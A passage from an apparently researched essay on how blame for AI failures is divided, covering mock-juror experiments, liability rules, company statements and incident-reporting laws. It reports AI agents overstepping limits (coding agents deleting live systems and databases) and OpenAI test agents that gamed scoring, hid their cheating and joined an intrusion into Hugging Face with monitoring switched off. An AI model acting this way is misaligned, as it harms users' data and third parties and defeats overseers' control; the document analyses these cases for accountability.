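P167 gave the machine's whole share to the deployer. P099 increased everyone's share in proportion, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". P033 raised the victim's share by 15 points and the user's by 10. The absolute leakage is therefore 25 points, more than the AI's 15-point share, because P033 also cut the deployer's share from 40% to 30%. On the proportional measure, the deployer should have received 47.1% (40 ÷ 85), 17.1 points more than it got.

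Nguyen and colleagues treated each participant's answers about one case as a record, and in 97 of the 389 usable records the participant assigned the AI some fault. They counted a leak when the victim's or the user's new share exceeded the baseline by more than a small tolerance. On the absolute measure, fault leaked in 71 of the 97 records (73%), to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. On the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 records (27%), to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10 and both in 3. The proportional measure excludes two records in which the AI had all the fault, because no one else had a share to enlarge.

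The results therefore depend most on the choice of baseline. American courts usually use proportional enlargement when a wrongdoer can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 California case in which the court proceeded "as though the insolvent or absent person had originally not participated", so that shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. That seems fair if the insolvent person had no connection to the others. But an AI system's developer trained it and decided what it could do without asking permission, which is a good reason to give the developer the machine's share.

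Giving the deployer the AI's whole share of the fault is harder to defend in some of the cases. In the kidnapping and diet stories, the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm, and the diet plan told people with kidney disease to see a doctor first. Going by the percentages for each story, these two produced 25 of the 97 records that blamed the AI. Someone who first gave the AI 10% of the fault for the kidnapping and later gave none of that share to the company may have judged the company correctly. Nguyen and colleagues use full absorption by the deployer to explain what they mean by a leak, without fully endorsing it as the right answer.

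Some of the leakage may also have come from participants simply changing their minds. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so the experiment can't show how much answers would have changed anyway. It is hard to explain why P033 blamed the deployer less by the AI's removal alone. The sample is also small, with 97 records from 74 people, and the evidence for leakage beyond proportional enlargement rests on only 26 records.

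### What a leak costs the victim

When the machine's share of fault shifts elsewhere, whether the victim is hurt depends on two kinds of rules. One kind deals with the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, compensation falls by the victim's percentage of the fault, so a victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

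The other kind deals with several defendants. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant partly at fault. The difference matters most when one defendant has no money, and an individual user will usually have less than the company behind the AI.

The following amounts are what the victim of the leaked novel would recover under comparative negligence, given the three participants' final shares.

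| Participant | Both defendants can pay | User can't pay, proportionate liability | User can't pay, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under these rules, moving some of the machine's share of fault to the victim always costs the victim money, while moving it to the user does so only if the user can't pay and the company doesn't have to pay for the user. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, so all three participants would leave the victim with nothing, since the victim had some fault from the start. Under that rule, the move would do the most damage to a victim who had no fault until a juror added a point or two of the machine's share.

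The Tesla verdict seems to be an example of proportionate liability. CBT News reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Dillon Angulo, who was standing beside her. If these sums are Tesla's 33% share, the full loss was about $129 million, and each percentage point of fault that jurors assigned to McGee instead of Tesla reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $1.3 million. The plaintiffs had already settled with McGee.

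Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception to proportionate liability. Two or more parties would be jointly and severally liable if they deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally caused a harm that can't be divided. The proposal has precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally make each defendant pay only its own share for negligence but keep joint and several liability for certain kinds of pollution. The European directive on defective products, unlike Colorado's rule, also makes companies jointly and severally liable.

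The exception would solve only part of the problem. In 23 of the 97 records, fault shifted to the victim alone, and joint and several liability doesn't restore money that victims lose because of their own share of fault. The exception would also apply to users. An editor who was 35% at fault for leaking a novel could have to pay the whole sum if the AI company went bankrupt, which is harsh on someone who had little control over how the system used uploaded files. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small AI companies might bear a heavy burden too, but think that stronger incentives to prevent harm justify that burden.

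### Do jurors bend the facts to suit the result?

A critic of the exception might worry that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim could collect everything from it. The third phase of the experiment therefore included rules with thresholds: joint and several liability, contributory negligence, and milder versions of both that some states use. Under the milder version of contributory negligence, a victim with 50% or more of the fault recovers nothing. Under the milder version of joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from a defendant only if that defendant has at least 51% of the fault.

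Participants rarely changed sides of a threshold. Those who had learned a rule with a threshold did so in 10 of 258 records (3.9%), and all but one of these changes helped the victim. Those who had learned only rules without thresholds crossed one of the same thresholds in 3 of 131 records (2.3%). When Nguyen and colleagues combined the four threshold rules, the chance of a result on the victim's side rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6. No single rule had a statistically significant effect.

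The few participants whose answers crossed a threshold did not admit that the rule had influenced them. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the company had given the user reason to think the novel was safe, a detail that was not in the story. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before.

The low numbers are less reassuring for some rules than for others, because participants could cross a threshold in the victim's favor only if they had started on the side that hurt the victim. By the researchers' criteria, only 137 of the 258 records began on that side and close to a threshold. The test was best for joint and several liability. Participants had given the deployer no fault in 58 records before they learned this rule, and they then gave it some in only two of them. Jurors who know more about a victim's suffering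 might be more tempted to shift fault to help. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue (2012), who found that real juries were less likely to give victims more than half of the fault in states where doing so bars recovery. Those states may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the bar was the reason.

Marquette Law School points out that a bar on recovery would matter in a more typical Autopilot case, since most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver. If McGee had been the victim and was found 67% at fault, he or his family would have recovered nothing in most states, no matter how much of that share was originally blame for the machine.

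A real trial could increase or reduce leakage. The mock jurors read a single paragraph about each case and decided alone. In a jury room, somebody like P167 might persuade the others that the company should answer for its system. Lawyers would argue about this too, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to emphasize the user's mistakes, as Tesla's did. California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously wouldn't prevent this, because a company can still point to other people's fault and a juror can move the machine's share without telling anyone.

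### The nearest human

When the machine's share of fault shifts to the user, the user can become a moral crumple zone, like the drivers blamed for the failures of partly automated cars. The anthropologist Elish (2019) introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by leaving the nearest operator with the blame, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

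One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Misleading readings convinced the operators there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error" in a headline. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects to accounts that focus on the operators and neglect the designers and managers.

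The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how formal rules can have the same effect. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. Elish notes that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault under those standards.

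Like the certification rules Elish describes, a verdict form without a line for the AI rules out fault in the machine before anyone has looked at the facts. But those rules leave only the pilot to blame, while the form still has a line for the company. Some jurors give the machine's share to the company.

The experiment also suggests that victims, like operators, risk taking on the machine's share of fault. On the absolute measure, fault leaked to the user in 48 records and to the victim in 40. The idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't explain the leaks to victims well, because the victims did not operate the AI. Perhaps participants looked for anyone whose mistake they could easily picture, such as a store owner who ignored two emails about backups.

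Elish studied news coverage and accident reports, mostly from soon after the events, and explicitly excluded legal liability. A case that reaches a jury may be closer to Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The public heard about the accidents almost two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish thinks moral crumple zones are more likely to form right after a well-publicized accident. If so, jurors who hear the results of a thorough investigation might shift less of the machine's share of fault to the user than newspaper readers would.

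### If the AI were an employee

Vicarious liability already moves an employee's entire share of fault to the employer. If courts treated an AI system like an employee of its deployer, the machine's share would go to the company automatically, as it did in P167's answer, and jurors would have nothing to redistribute.

In one Pennsylvania case, an employee's share of fault decided whether her employer could be made to pay the full damages. In 2014 a drunk driver, Cleveland Johnson, hit a pedestrian, Keith Spencer, and left him with permanent brain injuries. The car belonged to a labour union that employed Johnson's wife, Tina. The jury assigned 36% of the fault to the driver, 19% to Tina Johnson and 45% to the union. In Pennsylvania, a defendant with at least 60% of the fault can be made to pay the full damages. The trial court refused to combine the union's share with its employee's, but the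 appeals court reversed that decision (Panella, 2021, *Spencer, K. v. Johnson C. (opinion)*). Adding Tina Johnson's 19% brought the union's share to 64%, which made it liable for the driver's 36% as well.

An AI system's share could have the same effect. In the leaked-novel case, the deployer's 40% and the AI's 15% add up to 55%, so in a state with a 51% threshold, the victim could collect the full $90,000 from the deployer, even if the user had no money. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that if a company must pay for its employees' mistakes but can avoid paying for those of its AI agents, it has an extra reason to replace the employees.

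The comparison with employees is difficult because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and an AI system can't legally be negligent. A court would have to ask something like whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless. Some mock jurors readily attributed carelessness to the AI, and one wrote that "the developer and the AI both showed lack of care".

Courts would also have to decide what the AI's job was. The union argued that Tina Johnson's drive to a family gathering had nothing to do with her work, but the appeals court found that it could count as work because she was on call 24 hours a day and had the car for that reason. An AI agent that deletes a neighbour's records while fixing a website raises a similar question, though deleting files to free up space seems much closer to its task than a family visit was to hers.

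It may be even harder to say who the employer is. In the data-loss case, the company built the system and could easily have made it ask before deleting anything. But Mr U, the restaurant owner, gave it the password and told it what to do, much as a manager would. If a court regarded him as the employer, vicarious liability would make him responsible for the machine's whole share of the fault.

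## How do companies and incident reports state the cause of an AI failure?

Companies usually give the public their own account of what caused an AI failure before a jury divides the fault. Research on crisis communication suggests that companies suffer least when people see a failure as technical. Yet Amazon and UnitedHealth have defended their AI tools by pointing to the role people played, and OpenAI first blamed its models and only later its own missing safeguards. Reporting rules could lead to fuller accounts, but some don't require anyone to state a cause.

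### The advantage of a technical fault

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs used Weiner's work on causes and anger to develop situational crisis communication theory, a guide to what organizations should say after a crisis. It groups crises by how much responsibility people assign to the organization.

| Group | Responsibility people assign | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Very weak | Natural disaster, product tampering, false rumour |
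| Accidental | Minimal | Accident or harmful product due to a technical error |
| Intentional | Very strong | Accident or harmful product due to human error; misconduct by the organization |

The same accident moves from the second group to the third if people think an employee's mistake caused it. "Intentional" is an odd name for a group that includes mistakes. The group seems to consist of crises that people think the organization could have prevented, an idea close to what Weiner calls controllability.

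Coombs recommends a different response for each level of responsibility. After an accident, a company can make an excuse, for example that it intended no harm or could not control what happened. When people hold it strongly responsible, it should offer compensation or a full apology. In Coombs's studies, a full apology after an accident did no more for a company's reputation than an excuse with concern for the victims and information about what had happened. An apology also costs more, and an unusually generous response can make people suspect that the crisis is worse than they had thought. A company that follows this advice therefore has a financial reason to describe a failure as an impersonal event. Coombs insists, however, that the company should tell people how to protect themselves before it looks after its reputation.

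Experiments have repeatedly found that people think less of an organization when they hold it more responsible for a crisis. Aerossurance's *Psychology of Blame*, a commentary on an experiment by Naquin and Kurtzberg, concludes that people are less forgiving of a human error than of a technical failure. It also points out that most technical failures result from somebody's decisions about design or maintenance. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people were similarly lenient towards brands whose algorithms had made harmful errors.

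Coombs warns that managers need solid evidence for an excuse, and that when accounts conflict, people believe the source they trust more. Calling a crisis an accident also helps a company less if it has had a similar crisis before or has treated people badly. By that reasoning, blaming "a technical fault" should protect an AI company less each time the same kind of fault occurs.

Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, the companies' public responses and the media coverage, and found that several of the standard crisis responses can be effective. The study is useful because it concerns real failures, but it can't show that a particular response caused better coverage, since a company with a trivial failure may get mild coverage whatever it says. The sample is also small and predates the incidents in which AI agents deleted databases.

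### Amazon blames the user

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that AI coding tools had been involved in at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The best-known outage lasted 13 hours in December 2025 and involved Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon makes and sells. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let the tools make changes without oversight.

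Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or without one. It also said the interruption had affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, and denied that the second AWS outage had happened.

In its reply, Amazon didn't name Kiro or describe what the tool had done. It listed mandatory peer review for access to live systems among the safeguards it had added, but didn't say that engineers could previously work without it. The Decoder reports that they could, and that the tools had the same broad permissions as human operators.

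Amazon attributed the failure to human error rather than to its AI tool, Kiro, although Coombs's theory predicts that it would lose more by admitting a human error than by blaming a technical fault. But Amazon also sells Kiro. If the tool tends to delete things it should have repaired, every customer who uses it is at risk, whereas one engineer setting up one account badly gives other customers little reason to worry. In Weiner's terms, Amazon chose a cause that was more controllable but less likely to persist, and perhaps accepted some extra blame to protect its product.

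The users were Amazon's own engineers, but the phrase "user error" also makes the mistake sound like one a customer might make. Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the users' employer, so blaming any of these parties would lead back to Amazon.

Still, Amazon's explanation has some merit. "Misconfigured access controls" names a problem people can fix, as does "we gave an untested agent the right to delete", and peer review is a sensible remedy. The claim that the cause was "not AI" is weaker. Broad permissions let a tool do damage, but the damage also depends on which action the tool selects. A careful engineer with the same permissions might have asked first. Amazon could have named both the permissions and the tool's action as causes.

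Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports both Amazon's view that AI was involved only by coincidence and an employee's description of the outages as "entirely foreseeable". Both may be partly right. Any powerful tool can do harm if its permissions are too broad, which is why someone could have foreseen the outages.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry on the outages, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), errs in the other direction. The entry reports that Amazon blamed user error, but its own description uses machine-agent framing, attributing the disruption to the tool's "malfunction" and "unauthorized changes". If engineers had given the tool access to the system, its changes may have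 been authorized but unwanted. Someone who read only the entry's description might look for a defect in Kiro and overlook the permissions.

### A cause disappears from a document

Amazon faced the same question again in March 2026, after several serious failures of its shopping website in one week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document for a meeting about the failures at first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions. Tom's Hardware reports that the notes listed the use of generative AI without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor.

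Amazon said publicly that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Yet Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error have a wider impact than it should have.

Amazon's account describes at least four causes: an outdated page, a bad inference by the AI, an engineer who trusted it, and systems that let the mistake spread. Only the second directly concerns the AI, but it is hard to see how that inference could be unrelated to the failure. Perhaps Amazon meant that the AI was not the main cause, which would be reasonable. The company said it had updated its internal guidance, but an engineer elsewhere who uses a similar tool would learn more from these four causes than from the label "user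 error".

The deletion is harder to interpret. Managers may have wanted to protect Amazon's AI tools, or they may have found the first draft was wrong. Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI would support the second explanation. But early drafts can also contain causes that employees consider obvious and a company would prefer not to publish, so investigators have good reason to ask for them.

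People who have no product to protect may also blame themselves. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev lost years of course data while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. He later recovered the data with help from AWS. A small mistake in setting up a new laptop had led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish.

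Grigorev's account clearly uses decision framing, and other engineers can learn from it what to change. But it covers little of what Claude Code's developer decided. Claude Code lets users require the agent to ask permission before certain actions, and Nolan notes that some programmers prefer to give it more freedom to save time. Grigorev blames himself, which leaves open whether a developer should let users remove the last check before an irreversible deletion.

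### UnitedHealth says that people decided

UnitedHealth Group has also cited the role of people, but to defend itself against the claim that a machine had replaced them. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the American health insurer over nH Predict, an algorithm connected with decisions about care after an illness or injury. According to Killoran and Park, the families alleged that the algorithm denied care physicians had approved, that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate, and that the company counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing.

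UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says that nH Predict was only a guide, that the company never used it to decide what to cover, and that human reviewers made every such decision. The case was ongoing when Killoran and Park published their article in April 2026.

In this defence, UnitedHealth names the people who made the decisions but leaves out what influenced them. To judge the defence, a court would need to know how often the reviewers departed from the algorithm's estimate, how much time they had for each case and what happened to those who disagreed with it. If a reviewer approves every estimate, the algorithm determines the outcome even though the reviewer formally makes the decision. The company also doesn't mention that its managers chose the tool and set the reviewers' working conditions.

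The families' figures also need scrutiny. If the 90% error rate comes from denials that UnitedHealth or a judge overturned on appeal, it probably overstates how often the algorithm was wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It could still be a serious warning sign that the company should have investigated.

UnitedHealth could make the families' case harder by attributing the denials to its reviewers, although it might still have to pay, since an employer can be liable for its employees' mistakes. Thousands of people denied care by one algorithm can all complain about the same fault, but if reviewers judged each case separately, UnitedHealth can argue that each denial had its own reasons. Decision framing can thus spread responsibility across so many small decisions that the larger decision to adopt the tool becomes hard to see.

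Killoran and Park suggest using the public's complaints about AI to diagnose failures in such cases, and they distinguish three kinds of blame. If people don't understand what a system did, it may need better explanations. If they complain that it overruled them, it may have taken authority that humans should have kept. If they condemn it morally, it may have crossed a line that society cares about. The families' complaint is largely of the second kind, so investigators using this approach would examine how free the reviewers actually were to disagree. However, the article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether institutions can diagnose failures this way.

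### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI changed its explanation of the Hugging Face break-in over about five weeks. In its first statement, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its models had driven the incident and had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test. This is machine-agent framing, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* shows how easily a news outlet could read it as an attempt to blame the machines.

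In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed that it had decided to leave off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability to carry out cyberattacks. But it described this mainly as a feature of such tests. It didn't yet say that its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble.

The company's later account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists many more causes. Training had reinforced some forms of cheating, and the models rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it used elsewhere to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had also noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May, but the company failed to act in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks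 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signs.

This is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own failure, and much of it is decision framing, but it leaves out the most important details. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' activity was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for responding to an earlier security problem. It doesn't say whether the team that noticed the activity had tried to warn those leaders, or who had decided that the tests could run without monitoring. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and handled the early signs.

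OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The phrase is useful if it persuades other developers to check their own safeguards, and OpenAI expects other companies' models to reach similar capabilities soon. But a warning shot normally comes before any damage, and Hugging Face had already suffered an intrusion. The phrase also draws attention to AI's new capabilities rather than to OpenAI's decisions, which are the focus of California's suit. OpenAI made a much plainer admission when it wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

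### An independent inquiry with a narrow subject

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration under an agreement with OpenAI. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

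The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, mostly from a single week in July, and took no payment from OpenAI. They found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. The inquiry provides independent evidence about the agents, but the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for an account of the company's decisions. This is because of the inquiry's limited scope, which the investigators state openly.

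The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep records of incidents like the Hugging Face one and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. To do this, they would need to run the models, examine training data and interview staff.

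Describing a machine as an agent need not end an inquiry into human decisions. METR's proposal includes a question about an agent's "motives", which sounds like machine-agent framing, but the next question is how training and deployment produced those motives, which leads investigators back to the developer. The framing does end the inquiry when investigators stop at the agent's motives, as readers of a brief statement may have to.

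### What reporting rules require

Companies choose which causes to name in a press statement. Incident reporting rules could limit that choice by requiring the same information from everyone. But four of the best-known reporting schemes differ widely in what they require, and only some are binding.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a case, usually by sending a news report, and editors review it. Each entry identifies the alleged developer and deployer and the people allegedly harmed. The database doesn't require a finding about the cause or a description of what anyone did to prevent a repeat. Researchers have added likely technical causes to some entries through a separate classification.

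In 2025 the OECD published a voluntary common framework for reporting AI incidents, separate from its news monitor. The framework's 29 criteria are grouped into basic facts about the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, the system's task and any other information. A careful reporter can use them to explain a company's decisions, but no group is devoted to those decisions or to corrective action. The framework is better suited to comparing incidents across countries than to finding out why a manager approved a system.

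Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly its developer, to tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner in the most serious cases. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

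The duty to report begins when the provider establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that sincerely believes a failure was "user error, not AI" may therefore conclude that it has nothing to report. That conclusion is harder to defend because the act also covers incidents that a system causes indirectly. This seems to include a tool deleting records after someone gives it the wrong permissions, provided the system is high-risk and the harm is serious enough.

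The act scheduled Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026. However, the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, puts off the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until those rules apply, Article 73 has little practical effect. Separately, since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. Under a voluntary code of practice, their reports should also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

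California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days of discovering them. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can meet these requirements without stating a cause, identifying a deployer or promising to change anything.

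SB 53 also covers few incidents. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Whether the Hugging Face incident fits that category is debatable, because the agents tried to hide their cheating, but Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

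### Reporting the deleted database

Suppose the small firm's engineer wants to report the loss of the customer database to the AI Incident Database and the State of California, both of which accept reports from the public.

| Information | AI Incident Database | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The day of the deletion | The day of the deletion |
| What happened | An AI coding agent deleted a firm's customer database while fixing a login fault | The same, in a short statement |
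| Developer | The agent's maker | No separate item |
| Deployer | The firm | No separate item |
| People harmed | The firm and its customers | No separate item |
| Why it qualifies | An AI system harmed someone | It doesn't: no deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk |
| Developer's internal use | No separate item | No |
| The password and the missing second copy | Only if the description mentions them | Only if the statement mentions them |
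| Repairs | Only if the description mentions them | Only if the statement mentions them |

An entry in the AI Incident Database would give readers a much better idea of whom to question. The database summarizes each case in a standard sentence, which here would be that the agent's maker developed an AI system, the firm deployed it, and it harmed the customers. Naming both companies avoids the worst problem with machine-agent framing. But the sentence leaves out what either company did wrong, and a reader could easily conclude that the agent's maker was mainly at fault.

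The engineer couldn't complete the second item of California's report, because the damage was too small to qualify. Even if it had qualified, the engineer could have completed every item without mentioning the password. An Article 73 report would also be unlikely, because an agent that repairs login faults isn't normally a high-risk system under the act. The firm's most useful lesson, to keep a second copy of its records where the agent can't access it, might never appear in any official report.

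The firm's first description of the failure also affects whether anyone reports it as an AI incident. If the firm tells its customers only that "data was lost in an outage", journalists and volunteers have no reason to think that AI was involved, and the case will probably never reach a database of AI failures. Event framing can therefore keep failures out of these databases entirely, which makes AI failures look rarer than they are.

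*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes more informative incident reports and compares AI with aviation and health care, which collect extensive data on accidents and near misses. The paper sorts the causes of incidents into three types. System-related factors include the data used to train a model, contextual factors include malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, and cognitive factors include an agent's misunderstanding of a request.

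For the deleted database, the report might list three factors: the agent misjudged what its task allowed (cognitive), it had come across a password (contextual), and its training had not taught it to stop and ask (system-related). Each factor suggests a repair, and an investigator could trace each one to a human decision. But the classification doesn't identify those decisions, so the investigator would still have to ask who stored the password where the agent could reach it and who decided that the agent was ready for release.

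*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and share them with investigators on request. These records would help investigators test a company's explanation. For example, logs could show whether Kiro had asked for confirmation, and access records could show who had given it permission to act. Investigators would need approval records and interviews to learn why that permission was given.

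No study appears to have counted how often AI incident reports describe a failure without saying who acted, or how often they leave out a decision that investigators later found important. Researchers could begin with cases like Amazon's and OpenAI's, in which the company's first account differs from a later version or from its employees' evidence. Published databases alone would be unreliable, because an entry based on a vague press statement may look complete.

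California's reports will be difficult to study too. The law exempts them from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the state must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. The summary could show which kinds of incident are becoming more common, but it will not name the company responsible for each one.

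## Do impersonal explanations help or hinder the correction of errors?

A vague account of a failure may satisfy the public, but the people who have to prevent the next one need more detail. Research on organizations suggests that people learn more from a failure when they see its cause as something they themselves can change, and that they report more failures when they don't expect punishment. Leaving people's decisions out of an account to protect them could therefore encourage reporting but hinder learning. The best-known reporting systems remove much of the punishment but still record those decisions.

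*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) defines learning from failure as a process in which people identify a failure, analyse its causes, then look for a solution and carry it out. An impersonal explanation may make the first step easier and the later ones harder. An engineer may find it easier to report "the records are gone" than "I let the agent delete the records", but the first sentence doesn't tell colleagues how the records were lost or what to change.

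### Owning a failure

*'My Bad!'* (Myers, Staats and Gino, 2014) argues that people put more effort into learning when they attribute a failure to themselves instead of to factors beyond their control, and that they are more likely to make that attribution when it is clear who was responsible. Field and laboratory data supported this account.

*Organizations Don't Learn* (2016), a reposted magazine article by Gino and Staats, describes one of their studies, in which participants worked on two decision-making tasks a week apart, each with a correct solution that few people found. Participants who took responsibility for doing badly on the first task were almost three times as likely to succeed on the second. This comparison can't show that taking responsibility caused the improvement, because people who readily admit mistakes may also be more careful or more interested in the task.

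The argument about unclear responsibility applies more directly to event framing. If a firm's internal report reads only "data was lost in an outage", the engineer, the manager who approved the AI agent and the person who stored the password can each assume that someone else was responsible. Wording that omits who or what acted could reduce learning even if nobody is trying to avoid blame.

Another reason not to rely heavily on this research is that Harvard has revoked Gino's tenure after accusations of data fraud (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). The accusations concerned other papers, and Gino denies them and has sued the university. The trial was scheduled for December 2026 (Simonsohn, 2026, *Metadata Falsificada*).

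Gino also worked with KC and Staats on *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, whose findings fit the same theory. The study used ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons and more than 6,500 procedures. Surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from other surgeons' successes. KC and colleagues suggest that people tend to blame their own failures on outside causes, and so see less reason to change. However, the data cover how patients fared, not how the surgeons explained the deaths to themselves.

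A 2024 study of more than 300 heart surgeons, in which Gino was not involved, also suggests that people struggle to learn from their own repeated failures. Carnegie Mellon University notes in its summary of the study that biased explanations may be more common among surgeons than in other jobs, because surgeons' failures involve deaths and strong emotions. An engineer who loses a database may therefore find it easier than a surgeon would to be honest about the cause.

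If people learn well from other people's failures, detailed public accounts are especially valuable. Programmers who read Alexey Grigorev's account of how he let an AI agent delete his course data can compare their habits with his, which they couldn't do with a notice about an outage.

### Companies that blame themselves

In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens compared companies' explanations for bad results in annual reports from 1975 to 1995 with their later share prices. Companies that attributed bad results to causes within their own control did better than companies that pointed to outside causes. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the difference in share performance over the following year was 14 to 19 percent.

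The study doesn't show that the companies that blamed themselves went on to correct their mistakes. Lee offers a different explanation in Business Journal's *Companies Benefit by Accepting Blame for Poor Performance*: taking responsibility makes an organization "appear more in control", so shareholders think better of it. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may expect improvements that never come. Managers may also be more willing to admit a mistake when they already know how to fix it, in which case they admit it because they expect the company to recover.

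The result nevertheless complicates the advice from crisis communication that a company suffers least when a failure seems technical. A controllable cause makes customers angrier, but investors care more about next year's performance, and managers can remove a cause they control. Admitting to such a cause could therefore cost a company money in compensation but make its shares more attractive.

### When one culprit is easy to find

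Naming a person can also stop an inquiry too early. Vinit Desai studied death rates after heart bypass surgery in more than 115 California hospitals. According to the CU Denver Business School's summary (2015), death rates improved most in hospitals where the deaths were spread across several surgeons' patients. Hospitals where a few surgeons accounted for the deaths tended to lose surgeons but made fewer changes to their procedures.

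Fortune (2015) describes a hospital where half the surgeons had lost at least one bypass patient in two years. The hospital introduced new protocols, trained its staff and set up committees to look for problems. In the following year it treated a typical number of bypass patients and none died. This is weak evidence, because an unusually bad period often gives way to a better one even if nobody changes anything. The comparison across hospitals is more informative. Hospitals where the deaths involved only a few surgeons did not improve even after those surgeons left.

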